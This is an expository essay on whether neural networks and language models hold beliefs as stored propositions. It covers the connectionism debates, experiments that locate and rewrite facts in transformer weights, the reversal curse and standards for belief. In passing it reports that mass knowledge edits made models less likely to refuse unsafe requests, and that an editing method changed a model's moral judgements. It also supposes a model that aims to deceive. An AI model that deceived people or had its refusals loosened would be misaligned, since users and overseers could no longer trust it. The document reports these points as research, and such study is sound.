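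Egan also saw no need for one kind of state to play every role. Lasting beliefs could be stored in the network's connection strengths, while the beliefs active at a given moment could be patterns of activation. Defenders of stored sentences cannot fairly object, because Fodor required sentences only for beliefs that take an active part in thinking.

*Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, a reply by Forster and Saidel, offers a small network as a counterexample to the argument by Ramsey and colleagues. According to Egan, the network stores information in a distributed way, yet one can add or delete a single representation. Ramsey and colleagues could answer that whatever acts separately in such a network is not truly distributed. But then their conclusion would apply only to networks in which nothing can act separately, and it becomes much less likely that human memory works that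 way.

To find out why Alice really went to the office, we would ask whether she would have gone if her assistant had been away. We can ask the same kind of question about a network by changing one piece of its information and seeing which answers change. The question makes sense even for distributed weights, provided that someone can change one piece without disturbing the rest, which nobody had a way to do with Network A.

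### Could a mind think only half of a pair?

Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticized networks two years earlier for a different reason. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they agreed that networks can represent things, but argued that these representations lack the internal structure needed to explain how thoughts relate to one another.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare speaking a language with memorising a phrase book. You could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor argues that thinkers don't either, since anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. He and Pylyshyn call this absence of gaps systematicity. They were prepared to bet that it extends to animals, so that an animal able to learn to choose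 the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

Inference is systematic too. People who conclude from "John and Mary went to the store" that John went will draw the same conclusion from a list of three names. A system with structured sentences handles both cases with one operation that takes an item out of a list. In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, a single node stands for each whole sentence, so a designer could link the node for two names to the conclusion and leave out the link for three. They objected that although a network can avoid such gaps, nothing about being a network rules them out, so their absence from human minds would be an accident. They concluded that networks could at most describe how the brain runs a mind that works on sentences, much as circuits run Prolog.

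The connectionist Paul Smolensky accepted that systematicity needed explaining and proposed a way for networks to explain it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, describe his method, which combines a list of numbers for each thing (a filler) with a list of numbers for its part in the sentence (a role). Here is "John loves the girl" with invented numbers:

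1. Let John be (1, 2), the girl (3, 1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of beloved (1, −1).
2. Multiply each of John's numbers by each number of the lover role. This gives 1, 1, 2, 2.
3. Do the same for the girl and the beloved role. This gives 3, −3, 1, −1.
4. Add the two results. The activations 4, −2, 3, 1 now represent John as the lover and the girl as the beloved.

Multiplying each successive pair of activations by the lover role, adding the products, and halving the sum identifies the lover. The results are (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which together are the pattern for John. If John and the girl swap roles, the activations become 4, 2, 3, −1. No unit stands for John, but a network that can form one combination in this way can also form the other.

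Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that John's numbers are not physically present in the sum, so they cannot cause anything. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, thought that both sides had misunderstood what a mental language requires. In Aydede's view, the representations must have a combinatorial structure and the processes must respond to it, but the parts need not sit side by side. A network that met these requirements would have a new kind of mental language, not an alternative to one. Smolensky's answer would then support Smith's hypothesis, at least if observers may use the role vectors to decode the sum. Without those vectors, nobody would naturally read 4, −2, 3, 1 as a statement about love.

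The argument also has a weakness on the symbolic side. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an objection from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who considered a machine whose symbols include John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Such a machine could form "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", since its program might allow only one of them. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the designer would have to add a rule to create this gap, whereas a network needs extra work to avoid one. That is a reasonable point in favour of sentences, but it only makes them the simpler explanation, not the only possible one.

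### Systematic answers and systematic minds

Researchers have since tried to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge through training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on many small invented languages. In one language, "fep" might mean a disc of a certain colour and "blicket" might mean "repeat three times", so "fep blicket" means three discs of that colour. They tested whether the network could combine a word it had seen only on its own with the rules it had just learned. They concluded that networks can reach human-like systematicity and that this answered Fodor and Pylyshyn.

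Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the same model and reached a different conclusion. It struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training, and it behaved unsystematically even on many problems of the kind it was trained on. These failures come from one model trained on a narrow task. Large language models seldom fail on pairs like "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so an argument based on gaps in behaviour would now be weak.

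Their other objection applies even to a network that makes no mistakes. Imagine a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A table listing all four would behave perfectly, but it would not explain why every speaker has exactly these four. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing mental representations, not just correct answers. A perfect score therefore doesn't answer their question, because someone still has to find out what inside the network produces it. But if training reliably produces systematic networks because language itself is systematic, that at least begins to explain systematicity without assuming sentences in the network from the start.

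### Knowledge as a common cause

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies worked out a middle position between storing a rule and merely behaving correctly. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models. Suppose a network answers "Paris" to many different prompts about where the Eiffel Tower is, and "Berlin" to prompts about the Brandenburg Gate. It might have memorised the answer to each prompt separately. But if a single internal mechanism causes all the Eiffel Tower answers, Davies would say that the network has tacit knowledge, even if the mechanism does not look like a sentence.

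Davies set three conditions:

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must mean something, so that one can say which of them concern the same fact.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that concern the same fact must produce their outputs through a common cause.
- **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs must share some property that brings the common cause into play.

Changing a network's internals can distinguish memorising from tacit knowledge even when all the answers are the same. Disabling one memorised link affects the answer to only one prompt, but changing a common cause should affect the answers to every prompt about the tower. This also answers W. V. Quine's question of how we could tell which of several rules guides a speaker if all of them fit what the speaker says.

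The account helps with the program that records each new human as mortal. One procedure produces all these records, so the program has tacit knowledge that all humans are mortal, although it contains no sentence with that meaning. The account helps less with Network A, which has only one code for each sentence and so has no different wordings for a common cause to unite.

Davies himself denied that distributed networks could have tacit knowledge. In such a network, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs need not share a property that engages the same mechanism. Budding proposes a weaker condition for language models. These models represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and she argues that this similarity is enough to engage the same mechanism. As evidence, she cites experiments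 in which changing a stored fact also changed a model's answers to paraphrases.

Weakening the condition is reasonable, since it was meant to ensure a common cause, and changing the network tests that directly. The evidence is less secure. Budding notes that the changes did not always carry over to paraphrases and sometimes affected unrelated answers. She also notes that the method for locating a fact may not find the right place, and that the network may store a fact across several layers. She leaves open whether tacit knowledge involves belief. A mechanism used only to answer questions about the tower's location would be too isolated to count as a belief by Stich's criterion.

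### A demand for separate credences

*Semantic Bayesian World Models*, the 2026 paper that comes close to Smith's strong version, treats separate beliefs as necessary for a highly intelligent system. Suppose a security program has to decide whether a person at the gate at 22:04 is a courier or a burglar. If the household cancels its order, the program should become less confident that a delivery is due and change its estimate that the visitor is a burglar accordingly, without retraining. The paper thus makes propositional modularity a design requirement, and each belief has a credence, or degree of confidence between 0 and 1.

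The credences must also be consistent with one another. If one claim entails another, the first cannot be more probable than the second. A camera system that is 90 percent confident it sees a cup should not be only 60 percent confident that it sees a container. The paper argues that models trained on strings of words assign confidence to particular phrasings, so rewording or translating a question can change the answer.

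Refuting this view would take more than a pure language model that gives the same answer to a reworded question. A model estimating accidents in the rain, for example, would also have to count a car that a report identifies only by its model name, and give a report in Portuguese the same weight as one in German. Researchers could run such a test, which makes the claim more useful than a general complaint about networks. But a model that failed could still have beliefs, because people also break the laws of probability and respond differently to different wordings. The paper supports its conjecture with worked examples, as McCarthy did with the drive to the airport. These examples show that explicit propositions would help, but not that nothing else could.

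### What a defender of the hypothesis can say

A defender can deny that networks know anything. This is easy for Network A, but it becomes harder as networks take on the tasks that Cyc was meant to perform. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, only partly supports this denial. He considers it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare language model, which only assigns probabilities to the next piece of text until someone builds it into a larger system. But he finds it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in the model, and Smith's hypothesis is about knowledge. A defender who denies that the model has even this knowledge needs a reason other than the absence of sentences, since otherwise the strong version would be true by definition.

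Anyone unwilling to go that far can look for the structures at another level. Smith's second wording allows this because it doesn't mention language. Smolensky's sums and Davies's common causes are both candidates. But the hypothesis may then become too easy to satisfy. An observer with enough freedom to choose an interpretation could read a proposition into almost any set of numbers, and a thermostat's bent metal strip is a common cause of everything the thermostat does. A defender should therefore choose an interpretation in advance and use it to predict what will happen when someone alters the structure.

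The remaining choice is to give up the strong version and keep the weak one, that stored sentences are one way to build a machine that knows things. The 1990 networks are not evidence against the weak version.

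## Experiments that locate and rewrite facts inside language models

Nobody could change one piece of Network A's information without affecting the rest. Since about 2021, researchers have had tools for attempting this in language models. They look for the place in a model where a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, has its effect. Then they change some weights there and see which answers change. They study the factual association, a model's disposition to complete a subject ("the Eiffel Tower") and a relation ("is located in") with a particular object ("Paris"). This disposition is modest, and the question for Smith's hypothesis is whether these models have anything more.

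### How a transformer completes a sentence

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds another vector to each token's vector, which gathers information along the way. The value of a token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Researchers did much of the work in this section on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights.

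Each layer adds to a token's vector twice. Attention adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP, adds the result of processing each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Given the input "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model therefore has to predict "Paris" from the vector for "in", so information about the tower must reach that vector from the earlier tokens.

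The feed-forward block consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear step between them. The first matrix turns the running vector into a longer list of activations, one for each neuron in the block. The second turns these activations into a vector that the block adds to the running vector. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that this structure is almost identical to an existing kind of artificial memory. Each neuron has a key, which responds to some pattern in the text, and a value, which the block adds in proportion to the response. On this reading, the block looks up a pattern and returns what the model associates with it, much as the Prolog colour program looks up "snow" and gets "white".

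*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) tried to locate individual facts in these memories by picking out the neurons that contribute most to a fill-in-the-blank answer. It found that suppressing or amplifying those neurons changed how strongly the model expressed the fact. The effect is weaker than the name "knowledge neurons" suggests. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites tests in which editing the neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts.

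### Blurring the subject and restoring one state

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a more systematic search called causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model on the same sentence.

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every hidden state.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about what the sentence concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
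3. **Restored run.** They keep the noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that state carried information the model needed.

They repeated this for every token and layer on 1,000 factual statements. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state recovered up to 8.7 points, with the largest recovery at layer 15 on the last token of the subject. Restoring only the output of the feed-forward blocks around there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States in late layers at the end of the sentence also had large effects, as expected, since the model computes its answer from them.

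Restoring a state might help only by giving later layers the subject's identity. Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring a state while holding the later feed-forward blocks at that token to their corrupted output. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, so the subject's identity was no use until the middle feed-forward blocks had processed it. They concluded that these blocks take in an encoding of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies the relevant part to the end of the sentence.

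This is good evidence of a local cause, which is part of what clause (b) of Smith's hypothesis requires. But the restored states exist only while the model processes the sentence. To show that the weights store the fact between uses, researchers had to change the weights.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng and colleagues rewrote facts with a method they named Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats W, the second matrix of one feed-forward block, as a memory that returns the value v when it receives the key k, so that Wk = v. Changing the model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps.

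1. **Find the key.** Run the model on "Eiffel Tower" after each of 50 short random texts, record the block's activations at the last token of the name, and average them. The result, k\*, stands for the tower.
2. **Find the new value.** Search for a vector v\* which, if the block gave it as output at that token, would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower stays a tower.
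3. **Change the matrix.** Replace W with a new matrix that returns v\* for k\* and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

The formula for the new matrix is:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value we want and the value the matrix gives now. C describes the directions in which keys from ordinary text tend to lie, and multiplying by its inverse shifts the change away from them. The added matrix is called "rank one" because it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row.

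A small example with invented numbers, leaving out C, shows how the update works. Let the rows of W be (2, 0) and (0, 1). The tower's key is (1, 2), so W returns (2, 2). Suppose that this output leads to "Paris" and that (7, 2) would lead to "Rome". The difference is (5, 0), and the key's dot product with itself is 1 + 4 = 5, so Λ is (5, 0) / 5 = (1, 0). Multiplying Λ by the key gives a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0). Adding this to W makes its rows (3, 2) and (0, 1), so the tower's key now returns (3 + 4, 2) = (7, 2).

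A subject with the key (2, −1) still gets (4, −1), because its key doesn't overlap with the tower's. A subject with the key (1, 1) used to get (2, 1) and now gets (5, 1), which moves it some way towards Rome. Adding a sentence to a knowledge base leaves the other sentences unchanged, but a rank-one edit changes almost every number in the matrix, and it leaves other facts alone only to the extent that their keys differ from the edited one.

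To measure this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of false facts. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and they applied the same test to rewordings of the prompt. They also counted how often the model still preferred the original answer for neighbouring subjects, where that answer is still correct. The table gives the percentages for GPT-2 XL.

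| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rewording | Old answer kept for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary training taught the model the new fact but also made it apply that fact to most neighbouring subjects. ROME kept the fact nearly confined to its subject, and the change carried over to other wordings. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model continued "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie" by crediting him with the first vaccine, while it still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy. Budding relied on results like these when she attributed tacit knowledge to language models.

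### Where a fact is and where an edit works

A successful edit does not prove that tracing has found where the model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, the paper measured the tracing effect at various layers and how well an edit at each of those layers worked.

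Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where tracing found a larger effect. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. Tracing placed many facts in layers well outside the range that editing methods use, yet editing inside that range worked for them too. ROME succeeded almost perfectly at nearly every layer the researchers tried.

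Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at other layers. If so, an edit can change the model's answers without altering the stored fact. A successful edit therefore shows that the inserted association is a cause of the new answers, but not that the old fact was stored in the same place, or in any one place.

Tracing has some value because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where edits still work best. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that tracing and editing both identified the early and middle feed-forward blocks at that token, even in diffusion models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. Averaging over many facts can identify the right region even when tracing a single fact doesn't help with editing that fact, so this result is consistent with Hase and colleagues'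 findings. In practice, researchers don't always use tracing to choose the layer. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes tracing as either identifying the layer to edit or merely motivating a fixed choice, and *CounterMoral* (2026), which used ROME to change a model's moral judgements, skipped tracing and used the software's default layer.

Niu and colleagues raised a different doubt, that the methods may not be finding facts in particular. They applied the knowledge-neuron search to grammar in BERT, an older language model, and found one neuron that mattered for "this" and "that" and another that mattered for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" and "both" less probable. It also made "scattered" less probable, a word that usually goes with plural nouns but can grammatically go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". They concluded that the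 feed-forward blocks hold patterns of word use, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

The grammar result alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a memory could hold both facts and habits of grammar, just as a Lisp program keeps both in lists. But the result does show that finding a few influential neurons isn't enough to identify a belief, since nobody would say that BERT believes something about plurals.

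### An answer that several parts add up to

The search for a single location may also be misguided because several parts of a model contribute to the answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, measured how much each component of Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion weights, pushed towards particular answers. Their main example was "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four kinds of contribution:

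- Some attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, read the subject and push towards things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Others read the relation and push towards countries in general, such as Italy and Spain.
- Mixed heads do both.
- The feed-forward blocks also raise the probability of many answers that suit the relation.

Each contribution is usually too weak or too vague to determine the answer alone, but "Italy" is the only word that all of them promote, so it has the highest total when the model adds them up. The heads that read the subject do much the same thing whatever the question is. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball".

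This arrangement fits clause (b) badly if the clause requires one structure for each fact, because no component that Chughtai and colleagues describe is both necessary for the answer and specific to it. The fit is better if a distributed pattern can count as a cause, as Egan argued against Ramsey and colleagues. The total that produces "Italy" is a cause, but it forms only when a prompt supplies the relation, so it can't be the lasting item that a believer in stored sentences is looking for.

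### What an edit leaves unchanged

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing one fact in a language model also changes the facts that depend on it. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it isn't in Paris, and a visitor will probably hear Italian. Edits carry over like this in the colour program, where deleting the statement that vegetation is green also removes the colour of grass.

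One of the researchers' edits gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then list Prince among Carminowe's siblings. It should also name Carminowe when asked for the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name, or of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should still name Tyka Nelson, Prince's real sister, and give the same answer as before about who his mother is. The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions that relied on facts the model had right beforehand.

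Models edited with ROME and two similar methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent on these tests. They scored at least 86.8 percent on questions that used the alternative name but did much worse on questions that required reasoning. In GPT-2 XL, ROME averaged 26.5 percent on logical consequences such as Carminowe's siblings and about 38 percent on questions that combined the new fact with another one.

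The same models did better when the researchers left the weights unchanged and put a sentence such as "Imagine that ..." before the question. This method beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 on another. The models could often draw the consequences of a sentence in the prompt, but they did so less reliably after an edit to their weights. This is the clearest evidence in this section that an inserted association is not equivalent to a stored sentence.

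The blog post *But is it really in Rome?* examines a GPT-2 model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model writes fluently about the tower in Rome as long as the prompt contains the words "Eiffel Tower". When asked about famous sights in Rome, it writes about the Colosseum, and prompts about Paris still lead it to the Eiffel Tower. The post also describes an edit that changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model answered English when the prompt named her, but French when the prompt identified her by one of her films. Niu and colleagues found the same dependence on wording when they edited a model to answer that a lawyer, rather than a dentist, treats a toothache. The model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

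Some of these tests require answers that no believer could work out from the new fact. Someone who learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can't tell by logic alone whether the French moved it, Paris has another tower or the atlas is wrong, so an unrevised answer isn't always a failure. The toothache and actress examples are better tests because they require only recognizing that two phrases refer to the same thing. In these cases, the edited state mostly doesn't combine with other states in the way Stich thought beliefs do.

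Later work has improved on these results by teaching the fact differently. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained models on stories that put a new fact in context, and on reasoning about those stories. Introducing facts through stories helped with every dataset and method tested. However, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points to tests in which edits that had worked on the original prompt did worse when users asked natural questions or let the model answer freely. The older failures therefore come partly from inserting a bare association, and are not a fixed limit on what weights can hold.

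### From "A is B" to "B is A"

Meng and colleagues noticed that their edits worked in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needed separate edits. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same limitation after ordinary training, which suggests that the editing method alone does not explain it.

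In "The Reversal Curse", Berglund and colleagues invented people and descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and trained GPT-3 on thirty rewordings of each fact, all with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, GPT-3 gave the correct name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the name came first, it gave the correct description from the name 50.0 percent of the time and never gave the correct name from the description. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

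The failure affects real facts too, though the evidence is less clean because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a parent of 79 percent of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son when given only her name.

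People also find recall easier in the direction they practised, but GPT-3's failure was more severe. A student who has learned German from cards with the German on the front may hesitate when asked for the German for "dog", and we don't say that the student lacks a belief. After GPT-3 was trained on the name followed by the description, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one when prompted with the description. A link that runs only from Hawthorne to his work, however reliable, doesn't amount to the proposition that both sentences express. A stored statement such as `color(snow,white)` can be queried in either direction.

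The models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they understood that the relation is reversible. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) confirmed this with controlled data and attributed the reversal failure to the left-to-right order of training. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proved, under simplifying assumptions, that training only from A to B fills in the part of a weight matrix that maps A to B but leaves the part that maps B to A at zero.

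The obvious remedy is to train in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary text and reversed text that kept names intact, which greatly improved reversal. They expected ordinary models to keep failing at reversal even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare and may appear in only one order. The 2026 controlled study of reversal failures found almost equal accuracy in the two directions when the training data included both. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, Socrates is mortal, but a model should not complete "a mortal is" with "Socrates".

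A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions might store the fact once or as two separate entries. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models that had learned to do this through training that hides words and makes the model recover them. The activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier trained on the difference between them often could not distinguish it from the difference between two separate facts. They concluded that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

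Their evidence is limited because the models were small, the classifier could detect only linear patterns, and the researchers compared activations at the point where the model was about to produce different words. Still, it shows why correct answers in both directions don't establish that a model holds a proposition, since a phrase book can also list both sentences.

### Thousands of edits, one after another

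If facts in a model were as separate as propositional modularity supposes beliefs to be, an editing method should be able to make many changes in succession, as Cyc's engineers did for decades. *But is it really in Rome?* reports that ROME could make only about ten edits before the model deteriorated, though *Rebuilding ROME* later traced the most sudden collapses to a flaw in the original implementation.

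MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once, but it still damages the model when edits are made in a long sequence. AlphaEdit, published in 2025, tries to prevent this by allowing only changes that don't overlap with the keys of a sample of facts to preserve. In the miniature example, this would protect every subject like the one with the key (2, −1).

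Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, largely reproduced the original results. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 99 percent of the time, and 93 percent of the time when the prompt was reworded. But its score on neighbouring facts fell from 89 to 69 percent. The method remained stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Results on newer models were uneven, and large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and made them less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

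Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, applied edits one at a time, which is harder than the batches of 100 in the reproduction. They found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after only 2,000 edits, but that inserting all 10,000 facts in one calculation still worked. Liu and colleagues therefore derived an update that, after each new edit, produces exactly the same weights as inserting all the facts so far together. This update keeps the size of the weights within a fixed bound, while under older methods it can keep growing with every edit.

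After 10,000 single edits with this method, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer as its first choice 91.3 percent of the time, and its general knowledge score was 70.5, down from 72.5 after the first 1,000 edits. However, it gave the new answer on only 49.0 percent of reworded prompts. It kept its original answer on only 8.8 percent of the prompts that should have stayed the same, and that figure was already down to 11.3 percent after the first 1,000 edits. These measures are stricter than the ones in the table for GPT-2 XL, so the numbers are not comparable. The model did better on another dataset, with 84.5 percent on reworded prompts and 37.2 percent on keeping unrelated answers.

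Other explanations for the damage are compatible with this one. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's general ability depends on a few dominant directions in its weight matrices, and that repeated edits disrupt them. Protecting those directions improved results in sequences of up to 20,000 edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that some directions in models have very weak signals, so even a small edit there is large relative to the signal.

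Failed edits don't show that a model can't hold many facts. Ordinary training puts an enormous number of facts into the same weights without wrecking them, and researchers have successfully inserted 10,000 at once, which shows that the weights have room. The experiments do count against the idea that each fact is stored in a separate place. Ramsey and colleagues were right to expect that changes would spread, but wrong if they thought that no one could alter one fact more than its neighbours.

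### Reading the fact off the weights

Clause (a) requires something that observers would "naturally" read as a statement, and a local cause need not be one. The nearest candidate is ROME's pair of key and value. The key stands fairly clearly for the Eiffel Tower. But the model processes the word "Tower" before it reaches "is in", so the block must put out its information before the question is complete. *But is it really in Rome?* infers that the block adds many facts about the tower at once, and that attention later selects from them. At best, then, the location is one part of what the block adds, and nothing there obviously stands for the relation.

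People can label parts of these memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with the features that a separate network extracts to make a model easier to understand, and finds them nearly as interpretable. However, a label such as "landmarks" names a concept and doesn't state a fact about any landmark. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) goes further with edited models by identifying, from the weights alone, which layer someone edited with ROME and which relation the edit concerned. This works because a rank-one change leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights, so it is closer to detecting an edit than to reading the facts a model stores.

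If we decide in advance that the edited weights mean "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", we correctly predict the model's answers to reworded questions, but not its answers about the sights of Rome, the sights of Paris or most questions that combine this fact with another. A clumsier interpretation predicts the answers better, roughly "after the words 'Eiffel Tower', if a place name should come next, continue with 'Rome'". This is a rule about what to print, like the rules in the Prolog program that had no list of statements.

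This verdict applies to facts inserted in a single edit. A fact that appeared in thousands of training sentences, in both orders and alongside its consequences, may support the fuller reading. Finding out requires testing the states that ordinary training produced.

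## Tests of whether a language model's internal states work as beliefs

Researchers need a standard for deciding which of the states produced by ordinary training count as beliefs. The conditions on use described earlier, such as combining a sentence with other beliefs and revising it on evidence, assume that an engineer can find the sentence. In a language model, researchers must first find the state they want to test.

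### Four requirements

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose requirements for treating a language model's internal states as beliefs. One way to learn which of two claims a person thinks more likely is to offer a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. A language model cannot receive the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can read and alter every number in a network, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to work out what to write. They accept that belief in general may not need such a mechanism.

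- **Accuracy.** The tags should mostly be right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to explain its success.
- **Coherence.** The tags should be close to consistent, cover sentences built with "and" and "not", and stay the same when someone rewords a claim. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same tag as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
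- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the tags should work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the tags when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy walk, and someone shifts its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If it now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use.

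A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and none of the four is enough alone. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, and on those facts "true" can't be told apart from "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". Coherence doesn't separate these properties from truth either. The use requirement is closest to clause (b) of Smith's hypothesis and is the hardest to test, because nobody knows how, overall, a model turns what it represents into text. A model that aims to deceive would also do better with true beliefs.

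### Truth, or what people write?

A common objection is that a language model learns to predict text, and people write many false things, so its states might represent what people say instead of what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the aim of training with the means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and we track the truth about some things because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. Similarly, a model might predict text about the tides partly by representing how tides work. This argument doesn't establish whether any model does so.

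In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give a stronger version of the objection. They grant that a model's states represent the world but point out that not every representation is a belief. For example, falsely believing that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is a mistake, but imagining it is not. In a model trained only to predict text, a state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. If a false but simpler representation of the world predicted the text better, the model would be working as it should. They conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs.

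Hofweber and colleagues think further training can make the norms of coherence apply to a language model's internal states, because it can make truth part of the states' function. Most of the models people talk to have also learned from human ratings, which can reward truthful answers. A camera that connects the model to its surroundings might have the same effect, as might training text that developers chose because it was true. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a system to which the norms don't apply, such as a toaster, from one that violates them, such as a person with contradictory beliefs.

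Hofweber and colleagues' account makes belief depend on a model's history as well as its present states. If two networks had identical weights, but one's developers had selected its training text for truth while the other's had obtained true text by luck, only the first would have beliefs. No experiment on the weights could detect the difference. The link to truth is also indirect, because human raters reward what they think is true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that philosophers have a similar worry about whether human perception connects us to the world or only to how it appears.

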